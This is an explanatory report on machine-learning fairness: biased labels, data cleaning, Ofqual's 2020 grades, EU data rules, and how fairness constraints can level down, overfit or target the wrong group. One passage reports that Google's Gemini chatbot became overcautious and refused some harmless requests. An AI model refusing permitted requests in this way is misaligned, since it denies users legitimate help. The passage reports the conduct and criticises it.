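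Ceccon and colleagues also combined the two faults. In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of the positives mislabelled, leaving the group out produced a smaller gap than including it. But most of these differences were well within the variation between repetitions. The clearest was 13 points (±6), for unmarried people. The researchers warn against treating this as a reason to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce, carefully labelled records of a disadvantaged group to test a model rather than to train it, since a test on records with the same false labels would not detect the problem.

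A weakness of the study is that its "unaltered" records may already contain false labels. The COMPAS data, for example, count someone as a reoffender only if the authorities recorded a new offence. Because the experiments measure the effect of adding more errors, they can't show how much harm the original ones did.

### Why some models ignore false labels

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe a separate experiment, first published in 2023, that used medical images to test when false labels matter. The researchers mislabelled 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy. For each of eleven combinations of image collection and group, they trained ten models on the false labels and ten on the original ones, then compared the models' accuracy on correctly labelled images.

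Accuracy fell significantly only where a model could easily tell the groups apart, with an AUC of at least 90%. That was true of every chest X-ray comparison, but not of photographs of skin or of the retina, from which a model could predict sex with an AUC of only 64%. Jones and Glocker explain the result with a standard rule of probability, which adds up the groups:

P(disease | image) = Σ P(disease | image, group) × P(group | image)

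Suppose 60% of people with a certain kind of scan are ill, whichever group they belong to. If a quarter of the sick people in group B are mislabelled as healthy, the recorded rate for group B falls to 45%. If the scan also shows that a patient belongs to group B, the model estimates a 45% chance of illness and, with a cut-off of 50%, classifies the patient as healthy. If the scan doesn't show group membership, and group B makes up 20% of patients, the correct labels from the other group raise the estimate for everyone to 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 60% = 57%, so the model still classifies group B patients with this scan as ill.

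This agrees with Ceccon and colleagues' finding that false labels did little harm in the COMPAS data, where race is hard to infer. For photographs of skin conditions, both studies found that a model could predict skin type with an AUC of about 89%, but only Ceccon and colleagues found significant harm from a modest share of false labels. They measured true positive rates, which fall more than overall accuracy when a model misses sick people, and they compared only the two darkest of six skin types with the rest.

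The protection also depends on the group with false labels being small. If group B made up 80% of patients, the estimate for everyone would be 48%, and the model would miss the disease in both groups.

Automatic labelling can produce false labels even when no doctor is prejudiced or careless. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* used breast scans that had been outlined both by experts and by a program. The program's outlines were worse for women aged 40 or under. A model trained on the experts' outlines scored 4.0 points lower for the youngest group than for the oldest, on a 100-point scale of how well two outlines overlap. Training on the program's outlines widened the gap to 6.6 points. Developers who use one model to label data for the next could therefore widen such a gap.

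Balancing the sample did not remove the original gap between age groups. Each group already had 349 patients, and giving each the same number of easy and hard cases still left a gap of 3.6 points. Tumours in the youngest group were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, so their cases may have been hard in different ways.

### Rare top scores among English learners

A shortage of data may matter more when a model must recognise an outcome that is rare in a small group. *BRIDGE the Gap* studied five questions from a California science test for 13- and 14-year-olds. Human markers had scored the students' written answers 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers across the test, and on a typical question fewer than 4% of their answers got the top score. The researchers trained each model on about 1,400 answers to simulate a question with little data.

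All five models gave English learners too few top scores relative to other students. The gap between the two groups in the share of top scores was 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points wider than in the human scores, an increase of 3.4% to 9.0%. The suggested explanation is that the models learned what a good answer looks like mostly from fluent writers, and so missed good answers in less fluent English.

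The researchers then added 20 top-scoring answers by learners to the training data in different ways. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the gap.

| Question | Nothing added | 20 real answers | 20 copies of existing answers | 20 artificial answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 1.07 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
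| 4 | 1.56 | 1.70 | 2.00 | 1.70 |
| 5 | 1.35 | 1.31 | 1.19 | 0.50 |

A language model wrote the artificial answers by combining the content of other students' best answers with the style of learners' writing. These answers worked at least roughly as well as real ones on every question. Copying existing answers worsened results on two questions, probably because the copies added no new information. Nothing improved results on question 4. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, which was often about a percentage point.

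It is also unclear how much of the widening came from scarce training data. Leino and colleagues' formula showed that a model giving yes-or-no answers tends to predict a rare outcome too rarely, even when it makes as few errors as possible. Top scores were rarer among learners, so this tendency alone could have widened the gap. Comparing these models with ones trained on all of the roughly 140,000 training answers to each question would help separate the two causes.

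### Filling gaps and cleaning records

Developers often repair faulty records before training, and the repair can create a disparity between groups. The most common fault is a missing value, which they may replace with an estimate (imputation). Suppose two groups have the same distribution of incomes, with an average of $50,000, and a lender approves people who earn at least $55,000, which is 40% of each group. Incomes are missing at random for 5% of group A and 30% of group B, perhaps because more people in group B are paid in cash. If the lender replaces each missing income with the average, it rejects everyone whose income was missing, and approves 38% of group A but only 28% of group B.

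| Income needed | Would qualify in each group | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000 | 40% | 38% | 28% |
| $45,000 | 60% | 62% | 72% |

The lender refuses everyone whose income is missing under the higher requirement, which creates a 10-point gap against group B, but approves them all under the lower one, which reverses the gap. Imputation here acts like a very noisy measurement because it gives everyone with a missing income the same typical value.

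The lender could instead delete incomplete records, but this would shrink group B's sample by 30%. A program that deletes unusual values may delete a minority's ordinary values as errors if they are far from the majority's. The lender could also add a feature that records whether income was missing. This would let the model treat people with missing incomes separately, but the feature would also be a proxy for membership in group B.

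Guha, Khan, Stoyanovich and Schelter tested automated data cleaning on five datasets in *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making* (2023). They found that cleaning rarely reduced accuracy but was more likely to worsen fairness than to improve it. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss the harm.

The order of data cleaning and fairness correction can also matter. *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models* (2019) tested the two steps on data with added duplicate records. On one dataset, cleaning after the fairness correction left a larger gap between men and women than cleaning before it. A correction based on records that include duplicates may no longer balance the groups once the duplicates are removed.

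These findings are a reason to test the whole process, from raw records to decisions, each time a developer changes a step. *FairPrep* (2019) introduced software for this that lets developers compare imputation methods alongside methods of making a model fairer. But there is no agreed way to clean data fairly. *Data Quality Awareness* (2024), a survey, treated it as an open question whether existing methods could be adapted or developers needed new ones.

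### England's 2020 exam grades

A remedy for small samples can itself favour one group. The model for A-level grades in 2020, described earlier, relied on each school's past results, which were a poor guide for small classes. If a school had entered four pupils a year for music, a dozen past results were little help in predicting the next four. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, therefore let classes of about five pupils or fewer keep the grades that their teachers had proposed. Classes of up to about 15 received a mixture of the teachers' grades and the model's, and larger classes received the model's grades.

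Teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. Suppose two equally able groups of pupils would each have earned 25% A grades in an exam, but their teachers proposed 40%. The group in classes of four would get 40%, while the group in classes of 40 would get about 25%. Small classes were more common in private schools, so those schools benefited more. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges, where classes are usually large.

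In Chen and colleagues' terms, Ofqual reduced the variance in small classes' grades by accepting more bias, which favoured those pupils. Private schools already had more top grades in earlier years, so this was bias amplification, although class size may not explain all of it. Ofqual might have reduced the advantage by lowering teachers' grades in small classes by the average over-prediction. That would have been unfair to classes with strict teachers, and Ofqual had too few results from each class to identify those classes.

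Four days after pupils received their results, the government let them have their teacher's grade wherever it was higher. This removed the advantage of small classes, but it also made grades much higher overall and more dependent on how generous each teacher had been.

### What European law requires of data

The EU's AI Act will make some of these checks a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, lending and education. *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, requires the data used to train and test these systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. Developers must also state what they assume the data measure, look for gaps and for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent or reduce those biases. The duty covers how data are collected,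 labelled and cleaned.

False labels caused most of the harm in Ceccon and colleagues' experiments, so representative data would not have prevented it. The duty to state what the data measure may be more useful, because it could lead a developer to ask whether a recorded default, diagnosis or arrest means the same thing in every group. The article sets no numerical limits, so a developer has to judge how many records are enough and how many errors are too many.

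These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

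## Fairness constraints that are badly specified

A lender that can't get better records can still require its model to treat groups more equally by adding a fairness constraint, which limits some measured gap between groups. The developer has to choose which gap to limit, which group to help and what the model may change to close the gap. A mistake in any of these choices can widen the gap or harm the people the constraint was meant to help.

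### Where a constraint acts

A developer can apply a constraint before, during or after training. Before training, a common method is reweighting, which gives some records more influence so that group and outcome are no longer associated. (Amsterdam used it on a welfare model.) The weight of each record is:

weight = (group's share of records × label's share of records) / share of records with both

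Suppose a lender has records of 100 people in each of two groups, and 60 people in group A and 40 in group B repaid. Half of all the records are of people in group A, half are of people who repaid, and 30% are of people in group A who repaid, so each person in group A who repaid gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |
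| Group A, defaulted | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, repaid | 40 | 1.25 | 50 |
| Group B, defaulted | 60 | 0.83 | 50 |

After reweighting, the repayment rate is 50% in both groups. The model's decisions may still differ between the groups, because the features can be more informative about one group, as they were for the college applicants in Haider and colleagues' study. Reweighting also removes the original 20-point gap as if it were a mistake. If group B does repay less often, a model whose features identify its members will overestimate their chances of repaying.

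During training, the developer can limit the gap directly:

minimise (1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), subject to |q_A − q_B| ≤ ε

Here f is the model, xᵢ and yᵢ are the features and label of person i, n is the number of records, and the loss measures how wrong each prediction is. The groups' selection rates are q_A and q_B, and ε is the largest gap between them that the developer will accept. The constraint can also use error rates instead of selection rates. Another version replaces the limit with a penalty added to the loss, equal to the gap multiplied by a number λ.

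Selection rates are hard to optimise because they change only when someone's score crosses the cut-off, so most small adjustments to the model don't affect them. Many developers therefore limit a smoother quantity, such as the correlation between group membership and score, hoping that this will also bring the groups' selection rates closer together.

After training, the developer can adjust the model's outputs without changing the model. Suppose the lender approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. Approving someone with a 45% chance reduces accuracy only slightly, since the decision will be right 45% of the time instead of 55%. The most accurate way to close a gap in approval rates is therefore to approve people in group B just below the cut-off and refuse people in group A just above it, which amounts to a separate cut-off for each group. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley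 (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, proved that no other rule with the same approval rates is more accurate if the scores are correct.

One study compared separate cut-offs for each group with a training constraint on five public datasets. The constrained model used sex or marital status during training but not when making decisions. The table gives one group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other's, so 100% means equal rates. The separate cut-offs were as accurate as the constrained model.

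| Prediction | No constraint | Constraint in training | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to marketing | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves | 49% | 84% | 100% |

The training constraint slightly widened the gap in two datasets, and in the credit card data it also cut accuracy from 82% to 74%. Lipton and colleagues attribute the credit card result to approximations in the program they used, so other programs might do better. Another advantage of separate cut-offs is that the scores remain estimates of a known quantity, but using them usually counts as disparate treatment.

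A model can meet a fairness constraint exactly without achieving what the developer wanted. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, made this argument in a 2026 report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. If a hiring algorithm selects more men than women, fairness methods can measure the difference, but they can't determine whether it is justified or which people the employer should compare. A developer might then require equal numbers of men and women. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article on the university's news site, Cursor, Weerts objects that "there are a billion ways to achieve that", and not all of them serve the reason for wanting equal numbers.

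### Helping the wrong group

McConvey and colleagues tested what a college can do about a system it buys from a vendor and can't alter. They built a stand-in that predicted at enrolment which students would complete their programmes. They then applied six fairness methods to its predictions, without changing the model, and measured the results on 42,138 students.

Two of the methods widened the gap between international and domestic students. "Reject option" applies to students whose estimated chance of success is between 40% and 60%, and predicts success for those in the disadvantaged group and failure for the others. "Bias mitigation" uses a second model to estimate how each prediction would change if the student belonged to the other group, and alters some predictions in the disadvantaged group. The researchers' implementation of both methods treated the smallest group as disadvantaged.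 International students were the smaller group, but the original model already predicted success for a larger share of them.

| | International students | Domestic students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded (calculated from the error rates) | 84.5% | 65.8% | 18.7 points |
| Predicted to succeed, original model | 91.6% | 75.6% | 16.0 points |
| Predicted to succeed, reject option | 92.1% | 71.3% | 20.8 points |
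| Predicted to succeed, bias mitigation | 95.6% | 75.6% | 20.0 points |

The original predictions had a slightly smaller gap than students' actual results, and both corrections widened the gap in predictions. Measured against the actual results, the fairness methods amplified bias.

The researchers then reran both methods, this time treating the group with the lowest predicted success rate as disadvantaged. Reject option narrowed the gap to 8.6 points. Bias mitigation changed no predictions, because the researchers' version had built-in checks that worked only for a minority. For age and gender, the smallest group also had the lowest predicted success rate, so tests on those attributes alone would not have exposed the mistake.

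The methods also count a prediction of success as the favourable result, even though in this system the students predicted to fail get an adviser's help. Bias mitigation raised the share of struggling international students whom the model missed from 56.3% to 77.3%. The redirected version of reject option raised the share of struggling domestic students missed from 43.8% to 49.9%. If the benefit is getting help when you need it, international students were the worse-off group from the start. Choosing by group size would then have picked the right group by luck but pushed its predictions in the wrong direction.

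McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for corrections that improve the figures on a college's dashboard while the errors that students experience persist or get worse. They don't expect the exact error rates to apply to real vendors' systems. The group-size rule was also a feature of their own implementations, so a developer who chose the disadvantaged group deliberately could avoid this mistake. That choice requires knowledge of the institution and its students, which the predictions alone can't provide.

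### Closing the gap with irrelevant traits

A fairness constraint can target the right group but help the wrong people in it. The law often forbids using sex in a decision, so many constraints use it only in training, as in the comparison above. The model can then close a gap between men and women only by changing how it treats features associated with sex.

Lipton and colleagues demonstrated the result with 2,000 artificial job applicants. Past hiring had depended only on experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair. A constraint in training nearly equalised the hiring rates of men and women by giving applicants credit for long hair. The model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the employer would previously have hired, and accepted several long-haired men who had too little experience to be hired before.

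Suppose an employer scores applicants on experience and hair length, and men and women must have the same average score. Men average 11 years' experience and 8 cm of hair, while women average 5 years and 18 cm. Each centimetre of hair then has to count as 0.6 years of experience, which gives both groups an average score of 15.8. A woman with 12 years' experience and 5 cm of hair scores 15, while a man with 7 years' experience and 20 cm of hair scores 19. If the employer hires everyone above the average, he gets a job and she doesn't. Comparing men's and women's hiring rates would not detect this, because the unfairness is in who gets hired within each sex.

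The hair-length example is unrealistic, but the same thing happened with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme. Men and women had been admitted at nearly the same rate, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 59%. The constraint could raise the ratio of women's to men's admission rates only from 71.4% to 77.6%. The constrained model also rejected 43 applicants whom the unconstrained model would have admitted, including five women whom it classed as more like men because of their other features.

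Five rejections is a small number, but separate cut-offs could have avoided them, because lowering the cut-off for women can't exclude a woman who already qualifies. Separate cut-offs also brought the ratio to about 100% and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with the constrained model.

If the other features reveal sex perfectly, a powerful enough model can reproduce separate cut-offs for men and women without using sex as an input. Lipton and colleagues argue that this should be no less legally suspect than using sex openly. The constraint also gives developers a perverse incentive to add features that reveal sex but are unrelated to ability, since these make it easier to meet. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) objects that such methods ignore what caused the gap and could therefore amplify the injustice they are meant to address. In the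 hiring example, the employer might never ask why women had six fewer years of experience.

### Equality that helps nobody

Suppose a screening model finds 90% of cancers in group A and 70% in group B, and its developer requires the two rates to be equal. If the developer has no way to find more cancers in group B, the only way to equalize the rates is to find fewer in group A. The model then misses 20 more of every 100 people in group A with cancer, and nobody in group B is better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. Derek Parfit and others discussed it as an objection to the view that less inequality is always an improvement.

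A penalty on the gap between two groups' error rates can favour a model that is worse for one group and no better for the other. Suppose the developer minimises the sum of the two error rates plus λ times the difference between them, with λ = 2. If the error rates are 10% for group A and 30% for group B, the total is 10 + 30 + 2 × 20 = 80. Raising group A's error rate to 30% reduces the total to 60, although it helps nobody. This happens whenever λ is greater than 1, because each extra point of error in group A adds one point to the sum and takes λ points off the penalty.

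*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) calls a model efficient if no group could do better without another doing worse, and uses three prediction tasks to illustrate how fairness penalties can produce inefficient models. It recommends adjusting the weight given to each group's errors. Training then minimizes the weighted sum of those errors, which always increases if one group is made worse off with no gain to another.

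Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, who study technology and law, argued in 2023 that fairness methods often level down and that fairness researchers rarely take the measurements needed to justify levelling down. They proposed replacing equality with minimum standards, such as finding at least 85% of cancers in every group. The model above would then have to improve for group B but could stay the same for group A.

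This works only if the developer can improve the results for group B, perhaps with better features or more tests. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses that scarcity makes unavoidable from losses that the method causes. If a clinic has 50 appointments and gives five more of them to group B, group A has to lose five. Whether that transfer is fair is a separate question. But if the method leaves five appointments unused to equalise the groups, the method causes the loss.

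*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests keeping the equality constraint but adding a baseline for each group, based on how well off the group would be without the constraint, so that levelling down becomes impossible. Full equality may then be out of reach. A different approach is to maximise the result for the worst-off group, which permits a gap if closing it would not help that group. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that if a developer requires equal shares of each group to be above some minimum standard, the model could comply by lowering the share in every group.

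A defender of equality can also argue that a constraint may be justified even if it makes no one better off. If unequal error rates are wrong because they show that an institution treats one group with less care, equal rates may have some value in themselves. I find this argument more persuasive when the decisions come from a prejudiced official than when they come from a screening test, because equalizing the test's error rates would leave some cancers untreated.

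McConvey and colleagues' other methods show how a model can meet a constraint by getting worse at something the constraint doesn't cover. One method limited the gap between genders in the share of successful students correctly predicted to succeed. It met the limit by predicting success for nearly everyone. Fewer successful students were wrongly flagged as likely to struggle, but the share of struggling students whom the model missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men. When the researchers set the same limit for international and domestic students, the method flagged every student. Another method made the groups nearly equal by flagging about half of all students, or about 100 for each adviser at a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students.

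### Applying a rule where its purpose doesn't hold

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people. Users had posted historically inaccurate images it had made, including Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He added that the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

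The rule had a sensible purpose. Without it, a tool trained on unrepresentative pictures might show the same kind of person every time someone asked for a football player without specifying ethnicity. That purpose doesn't apply when the request, or the history behind it, determines who should be in the picture. Constraints on decisions can fail in the same way. Equal selection rates for men and women may be a reasonable aim in hiring, but they would make no sense for breast cancer screening. A developer therefore has to specify when a constraint applies as well as what it requires.

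### Removing a signal inside the model

Some methods try to make a model fairer by altering its internal calculations. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, and researchers can often find a pattern in these numbers that indicates a person's gender. Developers can remove this pattern, which is known as steering, to try to stop gender from influencing the output. But this constrains the internal numbers directly, and the effect on decisions may be quite different from what the developer intended.

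Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, tested this on language models that recommend films, books and games. They gave each model the same history of a user's preferences twice, changing only whether the prompt described the user as a woman or a man, and compared the two lists of ten recommendations. Output shift is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they share no items, with more weight on the top places. Internal shift measures how far the model's internal numbers changed. The table gives the three cases in which they measured both before and after steering.

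| Model and recommendations | Internal shift before | Internal shift after | Output shift before | Output shift after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, films | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.359 | 0.764 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, films | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, books | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.381 | 0.588 |

In the larger model, steering reduced the internal shift nearly eightfold, but the output shift more than doubled. The two measures were only weakly related even before steering. Across users, their average correlation ranged from 0.04 to 0.22, depending on the type of recommendation and whether the prompts varied gender, age or race.

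The output measure shows that the lists differ, but not that women got worse recommendations than men. Steering might also have made the model more sensitive to any small change in the prompt. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the user's favourite colour, would help to test this. Either way, a developer who checked only the internal numbers would have recorded a large improvement.

### When a constraint repairs biased labels

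The strongest argument for fairness constraints is that they can make decisions more accurate as well as fairer when the labels are biased. Suppose a lender has two groups of 100 applicants. In each group, 50 applicants have strong finances, of whom 45 would repay, and 50 have weak finances, of whom 5 would repay. The best rule is to approve only the applicants with strong finances, which gives the right decision for 90% of applicants.

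Now suppose that the lender's records wrongly show a random 60% of group B's repayers as defaulters. Only 18 of the 50 people in group B with strong finances (36%) appear to have repaid, so a model that can recognise group B will refuse all of them. The result changes if the lender must equalise true positive rates, meaning that it approves the same share of recorded repayers in each group.

| Rule | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
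|---|---|---|
| No constraint: approve strong applicants in group A only | 85% | 70% |
| Equal true positive rates: approve strong applicants in both groups | 78% | 90% |

The constraint works because the errors are random. The 20 repayers correctly recorded in group B are a representative sample of all 50, and 90% of both the sample and the full 50 have strong finances. Approving the strong applicants therefore gives a true positive rate of 90% in each group. Refusing everyone would also satisfy the constraint, but more of those decisions would disagree with the records.

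Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved a general version of this result in 2020. They assumed that the best rule selects the same share of both groups and makes errors at the same rate in both. They also assumed that bias affects only the disadvantaged group's positive records, which are hidden or mislabelled at random. Under these conditions, minimising error while requiring equal true positive rates recovers the best rule for a wide range of bias levels.

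In the lending example, the constraint is useful only if between about 44% and 89% of group B's repayers are mislabelled. Below that range it is unnecessary, because most of the strong applicants would still appear to repay. Above it, the constraint fails because refusing everyone becomes the constrained rule with the fewest recorded errors. The constraint can also fail at any level of mislabelling if the errors aren't random. For example, if the lender had mislabelled mainly people with strong finances, the repayers still recorded correctly would not represent those mislabelled.

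Cofone and Khern-am-nuai similarly argue that, in criminal justice, how much fairness constraints reduce accuracy depends on how errors are counted. Critics argue that the constraints make predictions less accurate, so courts would release more people who go on to commit crimes. But if arrest records overstate reoffending by Black people, as the two argue, a model that predicts fewer rearrests among them may look less accurate while predicting crime better. From their tests on the COMPAS data, they conclude that constraints don't necessarily reduce accuracy in predicting reoffending and may improve predictions of violent crime.

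Such an improvement is hard to verify because, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge, reliable figures exist for arrests but not for who commits crimes. The lending example has the same difficulty. If the lender's records were correct and group B really did repay less often, the constraint would reduce true accuracy from 85% to 78% instead of raising it from 70% to 90%. The records would look identical in both cases, so the lender would need outside evidence. It could recheck a random sample of group B's recorded defaults and count how many of those borrowers had repaid.

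## Fairness constraints that fail on new data or on groups left out

A lender can apply a sensible fairness constraint to accurate records and still find that it fails for new applicants. Training can only reduce the gap between groups in the training data, and the gap among new applicants may be quite different.

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 people in group A who repaid their loans and 50 in group B. Its model approves 80% of the repayers in group A and 72% of those in group B, both in the records and among new applicants. The lender then requires the two rates to be equal. The model already approves 36 of the 50 repayers in group B, so it needs to approve only four more to reach 80% in the records. A simple model usually has to score some trait common in group B more favourably, which also helps new applicants. A model with millions of adjustable weights can instead learn details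 peculiar to four of the rejected repayers, such as an unusual combination of postcode, job and age. The gap in the records then disappears, but the model still approves only 72% of new applicants from group B who would repay.

This is a form of overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training data that don't recur elsewhere. A very flexible model can also label every training record correctly. It then makes no errors in either group, so a constraint on error rates has nothing to correct. The gap in error rates between the groups appears only when the lender uses the model on new people.

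Chance can mislead a developer even with simple models. With 50 repayers in group B, the measured gap is typically wrong by about 6.5 percentage points. Suppose the developer trains 20 versions of the model, each with a true gap of 8 points, and keeps the one with the smallest measured gap. If the versions' chance errors are independent, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will have a measured gap of less than 2 points.

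### Chest X-rays and faces

Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, tested whether fairness constraints work in large neural networks. In one experiment, they trained a network on about 179,000 chest X-rays to detect five conditions, adding a penalty for differences between men and women in average loss, error rates or the rate of positive predictions. They calculated each penalty on the training images in some runs and on a separate set of about 45,000 validation images in others. The table gives the gap in AUC between men and women, in percentage points, averaged over the five conditions.

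| Penalty | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Average loss, on training images | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Error rates, on training images | 0.2 | 0.7 | 8.7 |
| Positive predictions, on training images | 0.4 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Average loss, on validation images | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Error rates, on validation images | 0.3 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| Positive predictions, on validation images | 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.4 |

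Five of the six penalties widened the gap on the test images. The network had clearly overfitted, since its AUC without a penalty was about 95% on the training images and 75% on the validation images. But there were only 234 test images, so chance could explain large changes in the gap. The validation set was much larger, and there the gap was small to begin with and no penalty changed it by more than 0.4 points. The experiment is better evidence that the penalties did little good than that they did harm.

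The results for face recognition are more convincing. The researchers trained a network on over 185,000 photographs of 9,177 people. Although 56% of these people were women, the network recognised men more accurately. To correct this, the researchers changed the training to separate the faces of different women more widely. They then tested the network on other photographs of people in the training set and on photographs of 1,000 people who were not in it.

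| Test | Men recognised | Women recognised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known people, original network | 89.0% | 82.7% | 6.3 points |
| Known people, corrected network | 87.5% | 86.1% | 1.4 points |
| Strangers, original network | 94.9% | 90.7% | 4.2 points |
| Strangers, corrected network | 93.8% | 85.7% | 8.1 points |

The correction nearly closed the gap for people in the training data but nearly doubled it for people who weren't. A developer who tested it only on new photographs of people in the training data would have concluded that it worked.

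Cherepanova and colleagues also tried to remove information about sex from the network's internal description of each face. Altering the descriptions of women widened the gap for strangers from 4.6 points to 8.4. Altering the descriptions of men reduced the gap to 1.8 points, but by levelling down, as accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women. A much cruder method, giving 30% of the men's training photographs the wrong man's name, worked better. It cut the gap to 3 points and slightly improved accuracy for women, but gave erratic results on X-rays.

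*Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) addresses overfitting and proposes making a network fairer by adjusting only its last layer. That layer has far fewer weights than the whole network, so adjusting it alone should leave less room for memorising individuals.

### Subgroups that a constraint ignores

A constraint can hold on new data and still hide extreme unfairness. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants and hires every man from group A, every woman from group B and nobody else.

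| | Men hired | Women hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
| Group B | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 50 |
| Total | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 100 |

An employer can hire 50% of men, 50% of women and 50% of each of groups A and B, and so pass any test that looks at sex or group alone, while hiring no women from group A and no men from group B. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) gave this example with race and sex in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, and called the problem "fairness gerrymandering".

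The obvious remedy is to test every combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no attribute, so ten attributes produce 1,024 subgroups. Nor can a developer demand equality for every conceivable group. The qualified people whom a model rejects are themselves a group, and its error rate for them is 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that simple rules can define from protected attributes, and they weight each violation by the subgroup's size:

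violation = subgroup's share of the population × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate|

For women from group A, this is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, far above a limit of 0.01. But the same limit would let the employer reject everyone in a subgroup that made up 2% of applicants, because 0.02 × 0.5 is exactly 0.01. Weighting by size prevents false alarms about tiny samples, but it gives the smallest minorities the least protection.

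To train a model under this rule, they have one program search for the subgroup with the largest violation while another adjusts the model to reduce it. They repeat this thousands of times. They tried it on data from 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime and comparing false positive rates across subgroups based on 18 mostly racial measures. The most accurate models had an error of about 12% and a violation of 0.025. Removing the violation raised the error to 21%, still better than the 30% from predicting low crime everywhere. However, they measured fairness on the communities they used for training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the fairness would hold for others.

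Correcting for sex also widened gaps between other groups in Cherepanova and colleagues' experiments. Only one penalty narrowed the gap between men and women on the X-ray test images, and it increased the differences between age groups. In another collection of photographs, the correction for women's faces reduced accuracy for all four racial groups. Accuracy fell most for Asian people, whom the original network already recognised least well, so the gap between the best and worst groups grew from 4.5 points to 6.5.

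### Large comparisons of fairness methods

Three larger studies, led by the software researcher Zhenpeng Chen (not the Chen who studied sample size), show how common such failures are. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods, some of them variants of one another. The tests covered eight tasks, such as predicting income or reoffending, and seven kinds of model. The researchers repeated each test 50 times, measuring the results on the 30% of records they had kept out of training.

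The methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases. They did so in 59% of cases when fairness was measured by gaps in selection rates, but in only 24% when it was measured by gaps in overall error rates. Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of cases. In 25% of individual runs, both fairness and performance (accuracy or one of four similar measures) got worse.

That last figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it includes tiny changes and compares each run with the average result of the uncorrected model. If fairness and performance varied independently, a method that did nothing would fall below average on both in about a quarter of runs. The differences between methods are more informative. Reweighting made both worse in 12% of runs, whereas a method designed to equalise error rates while preserving calibration did so in 68%. The results also depend on which measure a method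 targets. A version of reject option aimed at selection rates worsened both accuracy and the gap in selection rates in only 1.3% of runs. When fairness was measured by true and false positive rates instead, both fairness and accuracy got worse in 22.6%.

The study included four small neural networks, which did about as well as logistic regression. The severe overfitting that Cherepanova and colleagues describe may therefore mainly affect much larger networks or image data.

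Improving fairness on one protected attribute can reduce it on another. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, applied 11 correction methods to one attribute at a time, such as sex, and measured fairness on another, such as race. Fairness on the other attribute fell in 57.5% of cases on average, and in 88.3% for the worst method. Random variation alone would make it fall in about half of cases, so the better evidence of harm is that the fall was large and statistically significant in 29.1% of cases.

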